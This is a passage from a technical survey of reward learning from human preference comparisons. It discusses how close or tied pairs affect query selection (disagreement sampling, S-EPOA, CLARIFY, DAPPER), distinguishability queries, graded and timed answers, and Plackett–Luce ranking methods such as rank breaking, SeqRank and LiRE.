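The button sped up learning with both criteria, but information gain still did better than volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result. Both papers say that the button stops an identical pair from being the best query under volume removal, but this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1, an identical pair still removes a volume of 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67 for any query with three answers. At a threshold of log 2, or about 0.69, all three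 answers are equally likely for an identical pair, so it is an optimal query again.

The simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had the "About Equal" button, but this did not explain the whole benefit. When Bıyık and colleagues had the learner discard every tie, learning slowed on three of the four tasks and hardly changed on the fourth, so the ties themselves carried useful information. In another test, each user had a different threshold between 0 and 2, which the learner had to infer along with the reward. The button still worked better than forced choices, although knowing the threshold helped further. The simulated users followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed, so the benefit may be smaller with people.

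The method can also subtract a penalty, such as the time a question takes to answer, from each question's information gain. The group proves that the learner should stop asking once no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. One penalty they tried favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, because these may be easier to interpret and should reduce conflicts between criteria.

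### Does disagreement sampling favour close pairs?

In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues argue that disagreement sampling, which selects the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions vary most, favours close pairs. They assume that each model's estimate of a segment's total reward equals the true total plus a random error, and that the errors on the two segments are independent. The predictions then vary most when the true totals are equal, because the logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero. There, an error of 0.85 in the estimated gap moves the prediction from 50% to 30% or 70%, depending on its direction. At a true gap of 4, the same error moves the prediction only to 96% or 99%.

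The independence assumption fails when the clips are alike. A reward model that overrates one of two identical clips overrates the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel. Every model then predicts 50%, so the models don't disagree. The table shows how quickly the variance shrinks as the errors become more correlated, assuming the errors on each segment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

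| Correlation between the two errors | True gap | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, two equally good segments cause less disagreement than two unrelated segments with a gap of 3. The argument therefore works for behaviours that look different but are equally good, such as walking with long or short strides at the same speed, but not for near-identical clips. Mu and colleagues show a pair of similar-looking clips that disagreement sampling chose, but one example isn't enough to establish how common such pairs are.

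A related method picks the pairs for which a single reward model's prediction has the highest entropy. It lacks this protection, because the model always predicts 50% for two identical clips, and entropy is highest at 50%.

### S-EPOA: comparing different skills

S-EPOA tries to make the agent's behaviours more varied before the teacher sees any of them.

1. The agent first practises without a task. Its policy receives an extra input, called a skill, and earns an artificial reward for exploring and for behaving in a way that matches the skill. Different skills come to produce different behaviour.
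2. A separate network learns to predict the total learned reward of a run with each skill, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The system draws random pairs of segments that come from different skills. It gives each pair the score (1 + difference in predicted reward) × (1 + disagreement), with disagreement also scaled from 0 to 1, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher.
4. To perform the task, the agent uses the skill with the highest predicted reward.

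A pair scores 2 if it has the maximum disagreement but no difference in predicted reward, or the maximum difference but no disagreement. It scores 2.56 if both values are 0.6, so a pair with a moderate amount of each can score higher than a pair with the maximum of only one. But the predicted difference comes from the learned reward, so it may be a poor guide early in training.

Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA with their guessing teacher, using the 30% threshold. On Walker, the teacher could order 46% of the queries S-EPOA chose, compared with 24% under disagreement sampling. On Cheetah, the share rose from 33% to 48%, but on two Quadruped tasks it rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The teacher still guessed on more than half of the queries in every task.

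S-EPOA's agents earned higher returns than the baselines in most environments, but they had also practised for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps before the first query, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. In a test on the running Quadruped, the extra practice helped with either way of choosing queries, and choosing them by skill helped further. S-EPOA also beat the baselines with a perfect teacher, which Mu's group attributes to the clearer queries. But a perfect teacher can order any pair, so the variety of behaviour is probably useful in itself.

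### CLARIFY: learning from skipped queries

CLARIFY works offline, where the agent can't practise new skills and the learner has to find clear pairs among existing recordings. It trains a network, the encoder, to turn each segment into a point in an abstract space. The training aims to place two segments far apart if the teacher can order them and close together if not.

The ambiguity loss targets this directly. It is the average distance between the two segments in skipped queries minus the average distance in answered ones. Training on this loss alone can overfit a small set of answers, and the loss does not account for which segment the teacher preferred.

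The quadrilateral loss uses the winners and losers of two answered queries at a time. It adds the distance between the two winners to the distance between the two losers, then subtracts the distance from each winner to the other query's loser. For example, if the winners are at 0.9 and 0.8 on a line and their losers are at 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −1.2. Minimising the loss gathers good segments in one region and bad ones in another. Any two answers make a training example, so 100 answers provide 4,950 examples.

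The ambiguity loss treats every skip as a sign of similarity. If a teacher skips a comparison between a fast, hunched robot and a slow, upright one, the loss pulls the two clips together, even though they look very different.

Mu and colleagues use rejection sampling to choose new queries, which keeps some random candidates and discards the rest. They sort past queries by the distance between their two segments and calculate how often the teacher could answer at each distance. If the teacher answered 30% of the queries at short distances, 60% at medium distances and 90% at long ones, their formula would make a long-distance pair about 41 times as likely to be kept as a short-distance pair. The system then picks the remaining pairs with the most disagreement.

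The table compares CLARIFY with disagreement sampling and with a standard reward model that doesn't use disagreement to choose queries. A simulated teacher skipped the close pairs. Each cell gives the share of queries this teacher could answer, followed by the agent's success rate on the first three tasks or its return on Walker.

| Task | Standard reward model | Disagreement sampling | CLARIFY |
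|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 46.95%; 14% success | 31.67%; 57% success | 76.33%; 78% success |
| Hammering a nail | 50.33%; 0.1% success | 12.67%; 15% success | 62.67%; 27% success |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 36.67%; 23% success | 25.60%; 61% success | 68.67%; 68% success |
| Walker, walking | 36.28%; return 323 | 15.64%; return 646 | 46.86%; return 796 |

CLARIFY had the most clear queries and the best agents on all four tasks. Both of its losses contributed. On the sweeping task, agents succeeded 40% of the time with neither loss, 53% with only the ambiguity loss, 62% with only the quadrilateral loss and 68% with both.

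In the Walker trials with human labellers, CLARIFY obtained about 55 correct answers per 100 queries, against 36 with disagreement sampling. Its agents reached an average return of 421, against 266. Both were far below the 830 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward. Three runs are few, but the difference between the methods was several times the standard deviation of either.

### DAPPER: making behaviour easier to compare

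Kadokawa and colleagues trace many unclear queries to the way the agent trains. Each new policy is a small change to the previous one, so the agent's trajectories tend to be similar. DAPPER instead trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and compares its behaviour with that of earlier policies.

When the teacher picks a side, the answer trains the reward model. The "can't decide" answers help to train a second network, the discriminator, which predicts whether the teacher could order a given pair. DAPPER uses these predictions in two ways. They influence which earlier policy appears in a query, and they form part of the reward for the next policy:

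reward = 0.4 × learned preference reward + 0.6 × predicted ease of comparison with earlier policies

The agent therefore has an incentive to behave in ways that the teacher can easily rank against what it did before.

In the main tests, a simulated teacher judged the four-legged robot's posture. At the strictest threshold, 0.4, the methods that compared trajectories from a single policy failed to reach the target posture within 2,000 queries. DAPPER reached it, and needed less than a third as many queries as a version without the ease-of-comparison reward. Kadokawa's group estimates that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods, though that can still be hundreds. The extra training didn't make DAPPER slower overall, because it needed fewer rounds.

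With GPT-5 as the teacher, the share of queries without a preference fell from 47% to 24%, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 62% to 85%. The agent then reached the target posture, which the baseline did not.

The choice of earlier policy probably contributed little. DAPPER picks each policy with a probability proportional to e^(αD), where D is the predicted chance that the teacher can order the pair and α is 0.001. If the published formula and value are right, a policy with D = 1 is only 0.1% more likely to be picked than one with D = 0. Most of the benefit must then come from retraining and the extra reward. DAPPER also beat the baseline when the simulated teacher could order every pair, so more varied behaviour seems to help even then, as with S-EPOA.

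### Pairs that are too different

All three methods treat more different behaviours as easier to compare. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that options can also be too different, because people lose any common ground for comparing them. Their model represents each option as a point and assumes that a person prefers whichever is closer to an ideal point. If the ideal is at distance a from option A and b from option B, then

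P(A preferred) = σ((b² − a²) / (s√(a⁴ + b⁴)))

where s sets the amount of noise. The denominator makes judgements less precise when the options are far from the ideal. Suppose that someone's ideal setting for a robot controller is 1 and s is 0.25. The person picks the better option 75% of the time between 0.1 and −0.1, 98% of the time between 1 and −1, and 75% of the time between 10 and −10.

The Info-Synth method directly calculates a query with high information gain instead of scoring a large pool of candidates. It centres the two options on its current estimate of the ideal and places them along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. It then searches for the best distance between them.

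On artificial data, Info-Synth found the ideal point more accurately than random queries did. It also beat an earlier method when answers were noisy, although that method assumed a different model of the person. In tests on text summaries, a version limited to existing pairs predicted a person's choices about as well as a full search and chose each query much faster. Info-Synth also found good controller settings for a simulated wheeled robot. It suits this kind of task because a setting can be any number. It would be harder to use for recorded behaviour, because the robot may be unable to produce the two trajectories that a query requires.

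Nadagouda and colleagues did not directly test whether people struggle to compare very different options. Kadokawa's participants did not struggle, but they had a reference video and only two features to judge. People may struggle more often when options differ in many ways at once and the criteria conflict.

### When a close pair is worth asking about

Clear pairs are not always the most useful. When Mu and colleagues had CLARIFY choose only the pairs the teacher was most likely to be able to order, success fell from 77.50% to 61.33% on the dial task and from 68.00% to 48.60% on the sweeping task. They suggest that the chosen queries were too similar to one another. Another likely reason is that the learner could already predict many of the answers. Kadokawa and colleagues similarly found that increasing α gave DAPPER more clear queries, but setting it too high made the queries less varied,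 and the agent learned less from them.

In the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 2,000 queries on Quadruped. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy led to more ties than choosing them at random or spreading them evenly over the recorded behaviour, but it still produced better agents.

CLARIFY's results show the same pattern. On all four tasks in the table, disagreement sampling had fewer clear queries than the standard reward model but produced much better agents. If skipped queries counted towards the budget of 1,000, disagreement sampling learned to hammer from about 127 answers, while the standard model almost always failed with about 503. Some of this difference may be due to the code, because the standard model ran on another group's implementation.

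These results may be compatible with the case for clear queries, because how much information the learner loses on a close pair depends on which answers the teacher can give. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to A being clearly better, B being clearly better, and the two being equal. If the teacher can report all three, the learner gets log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, from the answer. If the learner drops every undecided answer, it gets 1.06 bits on average. If the teacher has to choose and guesses when the two are equal, the learner gets only 0.67 bits and can't tell which answers were guesses.

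The earlier analysis of disagreement supports this explanation. Reward models disagree little about near-identical clips, so many of the ties that disagreement sampling finds should be between behaviours that look different. These ties are the most useful, as they are in tie training.

The experiments partly support this. Lee and colleagues used disagreement sampling in all their tests of different teachers. Agents did well with the Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with the one that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. S-EPOA's teacher also guesses on close pairs, which would make avoiding such pairs more valuable.

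But the answer format can't explain all of these results. Information gain beat volume removal even when simulated users could say "About Equal", so the option to report a tie doesn't make every hard question worth asking. The threshold below which simulated teachers found a pair too close was also much lower in *B-Pref* than in the main CLARIFY tests, so close pairs may have done little harm in *B-Pref* because there were fewer of them. An experiment that changed only the answer format, with the same threshold and the same ways of choosing queries, could separate these explanations, but we know of none.

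## Asking which of two comparisons is easier

A learner can also let the teacher decide which pair to judge. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the distinguishability query, which shows the teacher two pairs of trajectories. The teacher first says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory in that pair, leaving the harder pair unordered.

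Suppose the teacher finds A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, and prefers A. If ease depends only on the size of the reward gap, the learner can conclude that

r(A) − r(B) > |r(C) − r(D)|

where r is the total reward of a clip. An ordinary answer on the first pair would tell the learner only that r(A) is larger than r(B).

### Why the size of a gap matters

The size of the gaps between rewards affects the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can walk slowly without any risk, or try to run and fall half the time. The teacher prefers running to walking and walking to falling. Rewards of 10 for running, 9 for walking and 0 for falling fit these preferences, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Trying to run is worth 5 on average in both cases, so the robot should walk under the first set of rewards and try to run under the second.

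One distinguishability query can settle this: is it easier for the teacher to compare a walk with a fall, or a run with a walk? If the first comparison is easier, walking is closer in value to running than to falling. Its reward is then more than halfway from a fall's to a run's, so the robot should walk.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example for language models. One model answers two out of three prompts better, but the other corrects a critical medical error on the third. Counting wins would select the first model, even though the second is far more useful overall.

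A complete ordering of the gaps would reveal almost everything about the reward. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 theorem by Suppes and Winet showing that such an ordering determines a utility function except for its scale and an added constant. The theorem assumes that the set of items is rich enough and that differences add up consistently.

### An example with four clips

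Kaufmann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the distinguishability query, describe its training loss as a composite of pairwise losses. A simple loss of this kind, which need not match Feng's in detail, has one term for the preference and one for the judgement of ease:

loss = −log σ(d₁) − log σ(d₁ − |d₂|)

Here d₁ is the learned gap between the preferred and the rejected clip in the easier pair, and d₂ is the learned gap in the harder pair.

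Suppose a robot walks steadily in clip A and lies on its face in clip B. It moves at the same speed in clips C and D, but takes long strides in C and short, quick ones in D. The reward model overrates long strides and underrates the steady walk. The teacher says A and B are easier to tell apart than C and D, and that A is better than B. The table shows the effect of one training step that adjusts the clips' scores directly, with a step size of 0.5.

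| | A | B | C | D | A minus B | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| After an ordinary answer on A and B | 1.19 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| After the distinguishability query | 1.55 | −0.05 | 1.63 | 0.87 | 1.61 | 0.77 |

The ordinary answer does not change the mistake about strides, but the distinguishability query reduces it, even though the teacher never said whether C or D was better.

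The second term of the loss pulls the scores of C and D together, much as a tie would, but the pull fades once the first gap is clearly larger than the second. With learned gaps of 5 and 2, the pull has a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.38 for an even-split label on C and D. The reward model can therefore keep a real difference between C and D.

### Which pairs to show together

Feng and colleagues choose queries with a scheme that balances how informative they are against how easy they are. The two aims can conflict. A distinguishability query has four possible answers, so it can supply up to 2 bits of information, twice as much as a forced choice between two clips. To get close to that, the learner must be unsure both which pair is easier and which clip in it is better. But the teacher should find both questions easy, which depends on the true gaps:

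| True gaps of the two pairs | Which pair is easier? | Which clip in it is better? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0.1 | Easy to say | Easy to say |
| 3 and 2.9 | Nearly a coin flip | Easy to say |
| 0.1 and 0 | Nearly a coin flip | Nearly a coin flip |

In the second row, the problem of close pairs comes up again because the teacher has to compare two gaps of almost the same size. The preference is still reliable, but the loss also treats the teacher's guess about which comparison is easier, right or wrong, as evidence.

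The query doesn't help at all in the third row, and such cases may be common if the learner uses disagreement sampling. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that pairs chosen this way often look identical to people. Its remedy was to let people skip difficult queries and to pick more of the queries at random.

A learner could avoid hard questions by always showing an obvious pair, such as a walk and a fall, next to a pair of similar behaviours. The teacher would answer reliably, but the learner could usually predict the answer and would gain little from it.

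### Is it worth watching four clips?

A distinguishability query shows the teacher four clips, so it is fairer to compare it with two ordinary queries than with one. If the teacher has to choose a side in each ordinary query, the answer on a hard pair is mostly a guess. The distinguishability query replaces that guess with a judgement about which pair is easier to compare. This should be an improvement if the teacher can make that judgement reliably.

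The advantage is less clear if the teacher can skip. Mu's labellers answered 53% of queries with disagreement sampling. At that rate, if difficulty varies independently from pair to pair, at least one of two pairs is answerable 78% of the time (1 − 0.47²). Four clips would then yield an average of 0.78 preferences with a distinguishability query and 1.06 with two ordinary queries.

When a teacher orders one pair and skips the other, the first pair probably has the larger gap, which is what the distinguishability query would have revealed. At a 53% answer rate, this happens for about half of all sets of two pairs. The distinguishability query adds most when the teacher can order both pairs but finds one clearly easier.

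The distinguishability query may also save time. Like two ordinary comparisons, it requires the teacher to watch all four clips and order the easier pair, so it is quicker only if judging which pair is easier takes less time than trying to order the harder one. An experiment that counts queries instead of clips or minutes will understate the work the format requires.

People seem to find it easy to judge difficulty in some cases but not in others. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) asked annotators which of two images of written characters was harder to label. It lists as one advantage that the choice is easy if you can read one of the two characters. One annotator found the comparison easier than labelling in the first two queries but difficult in the third.

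### When ease does not match the reward gap

The method depends on the assumption that an easier pair has a larger reward gap. This seems reasonable on average, since Kadokawa's participants hesitated less as the difference grew, but it can fail for individual pairs in several ways.

Clips can look different and still be equally good, like the robot postures of 37 and 53 cm when the target is 45 cm. If the other pair in the query shows postures of 45 and 49 cm, the first pair is easier to tell apart by eye. But a teacher who chooses the first pair must then guess which posture is better, and the learner wrongly concludes that this pair differs more in quality.

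In the abstract of *Comparing Comparisons*, people choose the pair that is easier to distinguish, but in its summary for general readers, they choose the pair that is easier to judge. The second wording is safer because it draws attention to which clip is better rather than how different the clips look.

An easy comparison doesn't always mean a large difference in value. If two walks are identical except that one robot stumbles slightly, anyone can easily pick the better one, even though the gap is small. A fast, hunched walk and a slow, upright one may take much longer to compare, even if the teacher would eventually prefer one by a wide margin. A learner that assumes easier comparisons reflect larger differences would overrate the importance of the stumble. Showing two pairs that differ in the same feature, such as speed, would reduce this risk, but would not teach the learner how to trade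 one feature against another.

### Evidence from control tasks

Feng and colleagues tested the query on tasks in which robots learn to move or manipulate objects. They report that learning was faster than with earlier methods and that the questions were easier to answer. They consider the method most promising for classical control tasks, where the best policy depends on how strong the preferences are.

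Kaufmann and colleagues measured how much an agent might gain from information about which return gaps are larger. They used 5,000 simulated queries per task, sorted random groups of 16 comparisons by true return gap, and trained the reward model on these rankings. The learner gets more information this way than from distinguishability queries, because it is given the better clip in every pair and the order of all 16 gaps. The table gives the average final reward over five runs without added noise.

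| Task | Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | Training with ranked gaps |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 | 5,345 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 168 |
| Walker2d | 2,531 | 2,364 |
| Merging into highway traffic | 11.6 | 12.1 |

The agents did better on three of the four tasks, but most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Even the large gain on Swimmer is uncertain, because the standard deviation with ranked gaps was 145. Knowing preference strength accurately may therefore help only modestly on some tasks, and people's judgements of ease would be noisier than these simulated ones.

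### Graded answers

A simpler way to learn preference strength is to let the teacher answer "slightly better" or "much better". The learner could convert each grade to a number, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* does. With 0.7 for "slightly better" and 0.9 for "much better", the best-fitting reward gaps are 0.85 and 2.20. These gaps are right only if the numbers match what the teacher means by each grade.

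Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the grades. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts one person's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and applies the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the top remaining item. For two comparisons, the probability of the observed ranking is

P = e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

where d₁ is the learned gap for the stronger preference, d₂ is the one for the weaker, and both gaps are positive if the model agrees with the person's choices. The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. Gaps of 2 and 0.5 give the ranking a probability of 46%, while the same gaps in the wrong order give 14%. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

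Graded answers can supply many comparisons of gaps. If one person marks ten pairs "much better" and ten other pairs "slightly better", the learner can infer that each of the first ten gaps is larger than each of the other ten, which gives 100 comparisons. Ten distinguishability queries would show the same number of clips but give only ten comparisons. However, the person grading has to apply the same standard throughout, whereas a distinguishability query shows both pairs at once.

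Kaufmann's group tested the method on real data from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these grades raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The researchers suggest that the gain was small because people's reports of preference strength are noisy and because one grade was much more common than the other, which limited the number of useful rankings.

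Measuring strength by how closely four annotators agreed on each pair worked much better, and accuracy rose by 3.0 points. The ranking method can therefore help when the signal is good, but this signal requires several people to judge the same pair.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked the grades in HelpSteer3, another dataset of chatbot comparisons, by testing whether some annotators' grades predicted a held-out annotator's choice. The results suggest that the grades carry relevant information, but they do not establish that the steps between grades are equal, which is a reason to use the order of the grades instead of fixed numbers.

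### Response time

The time a teacher takes to answer may also indicate preference strength, and it requires no extra effort from the teacher. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence builds up faster when the two options differ more in value, so quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences.

Differences between people can easily hide this pattern. In one of Kaufmann's simulations, the response time depends on the gap as follows:

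time = shortest time + (longest time − shortest time) / (|gap| + 1)

If one person's response times range from 1 to 5 seconds, they take 2 seconds over a pair with a gap of 3. Someone twice as slow takes 4 seconds over the same pair, but 4 seconds from the faster person would indicate a gap of only 1/3. ResponseRank therefore sorts response times separately for each person.

In simulations with such differences in speed, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to perform equally well. Shuffling the response times made it clearly worse, so the benefit came from the timing information. But on MultiPref, real response times were not a useful signal. The crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the answers by category and justify their choices, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Long texts also take longer to read, regardless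 of preference. Comparing short robot clips of equal length by pressing a single button would avoid both problems, although tiredness and conflicting criteria could still slow the teacher down.

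## How a ranking of several trajectories is collected and used

ResponseRank sorts comparisons by the strength of the preference. A learner can also collect a ranking of the trajectories themselves. The teacher can either watch several clips and put them all in order in a single answer, or answer ordinary two-clip queries, which the system picks so that the answers form a ranked list.

Close pairs are a problem however the ranking is collected. A teacher who ranks the whole set at once has to order every close pair in it. When the system builds the ranking from pairwise answers, it infers the order of many pairs the teacher never compared, so one doubtful answer can affect several of them.

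### The Plackett–Luce model

ResponseRank applies the Plackett–Luce model to comparisons, but the model also works for the segments themselves. The teacher picks the best segment in the set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the probability of each choice as

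P(A is the best) = e^r(A) / (sum of e^r over all segments still in the set)

where r is a segment's summed reward. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of these choices. For three segments, it is

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

With two segments, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. To train the reward model, the system minimises the negative log-probability of each ranking it has collected.

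Suppose that A, B and C have summed rewards of 2, 1 and 0.9. The teacher names A as the best with probability 7.39/12.57, or 0.59, and then prefers B to C with probability 2.72/5.18, or 0.525. The six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (the true order) | 0.31 |
| A, C, B | 0.28 |
| B, A, C | 0.16 |
| C, A, B | 0.14 |
| B, C, A | 0.05 |
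| C, B, A | 0.05 |

The ranking still includes the close pair, B and C, as its last choice, and that choice is nearly random. The loss gives it the same weight as any other choice. Even if the learned rewards are exactly right, the ranking A, C, B pushes C's reward up and B's down with a strength of 0.525, while the true ranking, A, B, C, pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.475.

The teacher can avoid this by naming only the best segment, which leaves B and C unordered. The loss then uses only that first choice, which is A 59% of the time. This doesn't help when the two best segments are the close ones. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the teacher would correctly name the best segment only 49% of the time, but the worst 82% of the time.

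### Longer rankings contain closer pairs

A long ranking almost always includes a close pair. If the system draws n segments at random and their returns are spread evenly over a range, the closest two are on average 1/(n² − 1) of the range apart. This gap is a third of the range for two segments, an eighth for three and a twenty-fourth for five. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), which learns preferences from small ranked sets, reports a similar effect. As the sets grew from three alternatives to five, the mean distance between alternatives fell from 0.120 to 0.090, and the order of closer alternatives was easier to reverse.

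Because people also have limited memory for ranking trajectories, Zhu's group considers only short rankings and cites a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at once.

AI teachers don't get tired, but they may still be unable to see small differences. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranks three, four or five images of a robot arm by progress on a task. The researchers varied the number because a larger set gives more comparisons but may include images that are hard to tell apart. When the model compares only two images, the system drops the pair if the model gives no preference. When it ranks a set, it has to order every image, so it can't skip one close pair and rank the rest. The system discards the whole answer if the ranking is invalid.

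The loss can also allow for mistakes in the ranking. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, suggest this for language models, with near-ties as one of the reasons a ranking may be wrong. Their loss is

(1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst possible ranking

where ρ sets how much to distrust the teacher. Finding the worst ranking is easy, because it is always the one that sorts the segments from the lowest learned reward to the highest. For the example above, with ρ at 0.1 and correct learned rewards, the loss on the true ranking rises from 1.18 to 1.35.

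With two segments and a reward model that agrees with the teacher, this correction is the same as a softened label such as (0.95, 0.05), which Lee and colleagues tested in *B-Pref*. With more segments, it guards against a complete reversal of the ranking, but a teacher who struggles with close pairs mostly swaps neighbouring segments. The correction therefore shrinks all the learned reward gaps, including those between segments that the teacher could order easily.

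### Rank breaking

Many systems split the ranking into all the pairwise preferences it implies, which is called rank breaking, and train on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss instead of using the Plackett–Luce formula. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the example of the ranking b, a, c, d, which breaks into six pairs: b beats a, c and d; a beats c and d; and c beats d. If the teacher had named only the best of the four, there would be three pairs.

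Under the Plackett–Luce model, each of these pairs on its own follows the Bradley–Terry formula. In the earlier example, A comes before B in three of the six rankings, with a total probability of 0.73, which is what Bradley–Terry gives for a gap of 1. But the pairs are not independent. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the last pair adds no information. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, in which each segment beats one of the others, but three separate Bradley–Terry answers about A, B and C would contradict each other in this way 19% of the time.

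*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an equivalent description of the model that shows where the dependence comes from. The teacher perceives each segment's reward with a random error and sorts the segments by perceived reward. All of a segment's comparisons share the same error, so a segment that happens to look better than it is can beat several others at once. Rank breaking then counts this one misperception as several independent pieces of evidence.

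Breaking complete rankings into pairs does not bias the result. Zhu's group proves that rewards fitted to these pairs converge to the true ones, as do those fitted with the full Plackett–Luce formula. The statistical tests in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) require independent pairs, so the paper breaks each ranking into pairs that share no items. A ranking of four items then yields only two pairs instead of six.

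Partial rankings are riskier. Khetan and Oh explain that if training uses a pair of segments, it must also pair the winner with every other segment ranked below it and weight these pairs equally. Otherwise, the estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data. An answer naming only the best segment meets this condition, but one naming only the worst does not.

In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.9, suppose the system collects a very large number of answers and breaks them into pairs. The fitted gap between A and B is 1, which is correct, if the teacher always names the best segment, but 1.38 if the teacher always names the worst. Asking for the worst segment can still be a good way to avoid a close pair at the top, but the system should then fit the Plackett–Luce probability of that answer instead of breaking it into pairs.

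### How InstructGPT handled correlated pairs

The best-known use of rank breaking is in training InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. The contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked them. OpenAI encouraged them to give two answers the same rank if they seemed similar in quality. The published loss covers only pairs with a preferred answer, not ties.

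Nine answers give 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because it was in effect training on each answer up to eight times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the network had to score each answer only once per step.

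The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another benefit of averaging. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four, because it gives 36 pairs instead of 6. Averaging doesn't make the pairs independent, but it keeps one long ranking from counting as dozens of unrelated judgements. It also makes sense for robot clips, since a ranking reuses each clip in the same way.

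### SeqRank: comparing each new trajectory with an earlier one

A teacher who can't rank five clips at once may still be able to compare two. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed SeqRank to get extra pairs out of ordinary two-clip queries. Each query shows one new segment, the challenger, and one that the teacher has already seen, the defender. There are two versions:

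- **Sequential comparison.** The defender is the most recent segment.
- **Root comparison.** The defender is the best segment so far. If the challenger wins, it becomes the next defender.

SeqRank then adds pairs by transitivity. If the teacher prefers A to B and B to C, the system records that A is better than C without asking the teacher.

Suppose five segments with returns of 2, 5, 1, 8 and 6 arrive in that order, as at the start of an example in the paper. Sequential and root comparison each use four questions. In sequential comparison, 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1, 8 beats 1 and 8 beats 6. No two of these answers can be chained to infer another, so they give only four ordered pairs. In root comparison, 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1, 8 beats 5 and 8 beats 6. Since 8 beats 5, it must also beat 2 and 1, which makes six ordered pairs. The remaining four pairs, such as 6 and 5, stay unordered.

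With segments in random order, sequential comparison yields about 1.4 pairs per answer on average, and root comparison approaches two. Root comparison also makes the pairs more dependent on one another, because the best segment appears in so many of them. Hwang and colleagues calculate that the number of other pairs related to any one pair can grow linearly with the number of segments in root comparison, but grows only logarithmically in sequential comparison.

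Root comparison should also involve fewer close pairs, because most challengers are clearly worse than the best segment so far. But this makes the answers predictable. If the segments arrive in random order, the twentieth has only a 5% chance of beating all the earlier ones. The study's participants still found root comparison the most satisfying version and said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite.

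SeqRank doesn't let the teacher declare a tie or skip a comparison. Hwang and colleagues assume that one of any two segments is always better, so the teacher has to guess when two segments are very similar, and the system uses these guesses to infer preferences for other pairs.

### LiRE: building a list by binary insertion

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build complete lists instead of fragments, and they let the teacher report ties. Their method, LiRE, keeps a list of groups ordered from worst to best, where each group contains segments that the system regards as equal. It adds a new segment as follows:

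1. The teacher compares the new segment with a member of the middle group.
2. If the two are equal, the new segment joins that group and the search ends.
3. If the new segment is worse, the search continues among the lower groups. If it is better, the search continues among the higher ones.
4. If no groups are left to search, the new segment forms a group of its own at that point in the list.

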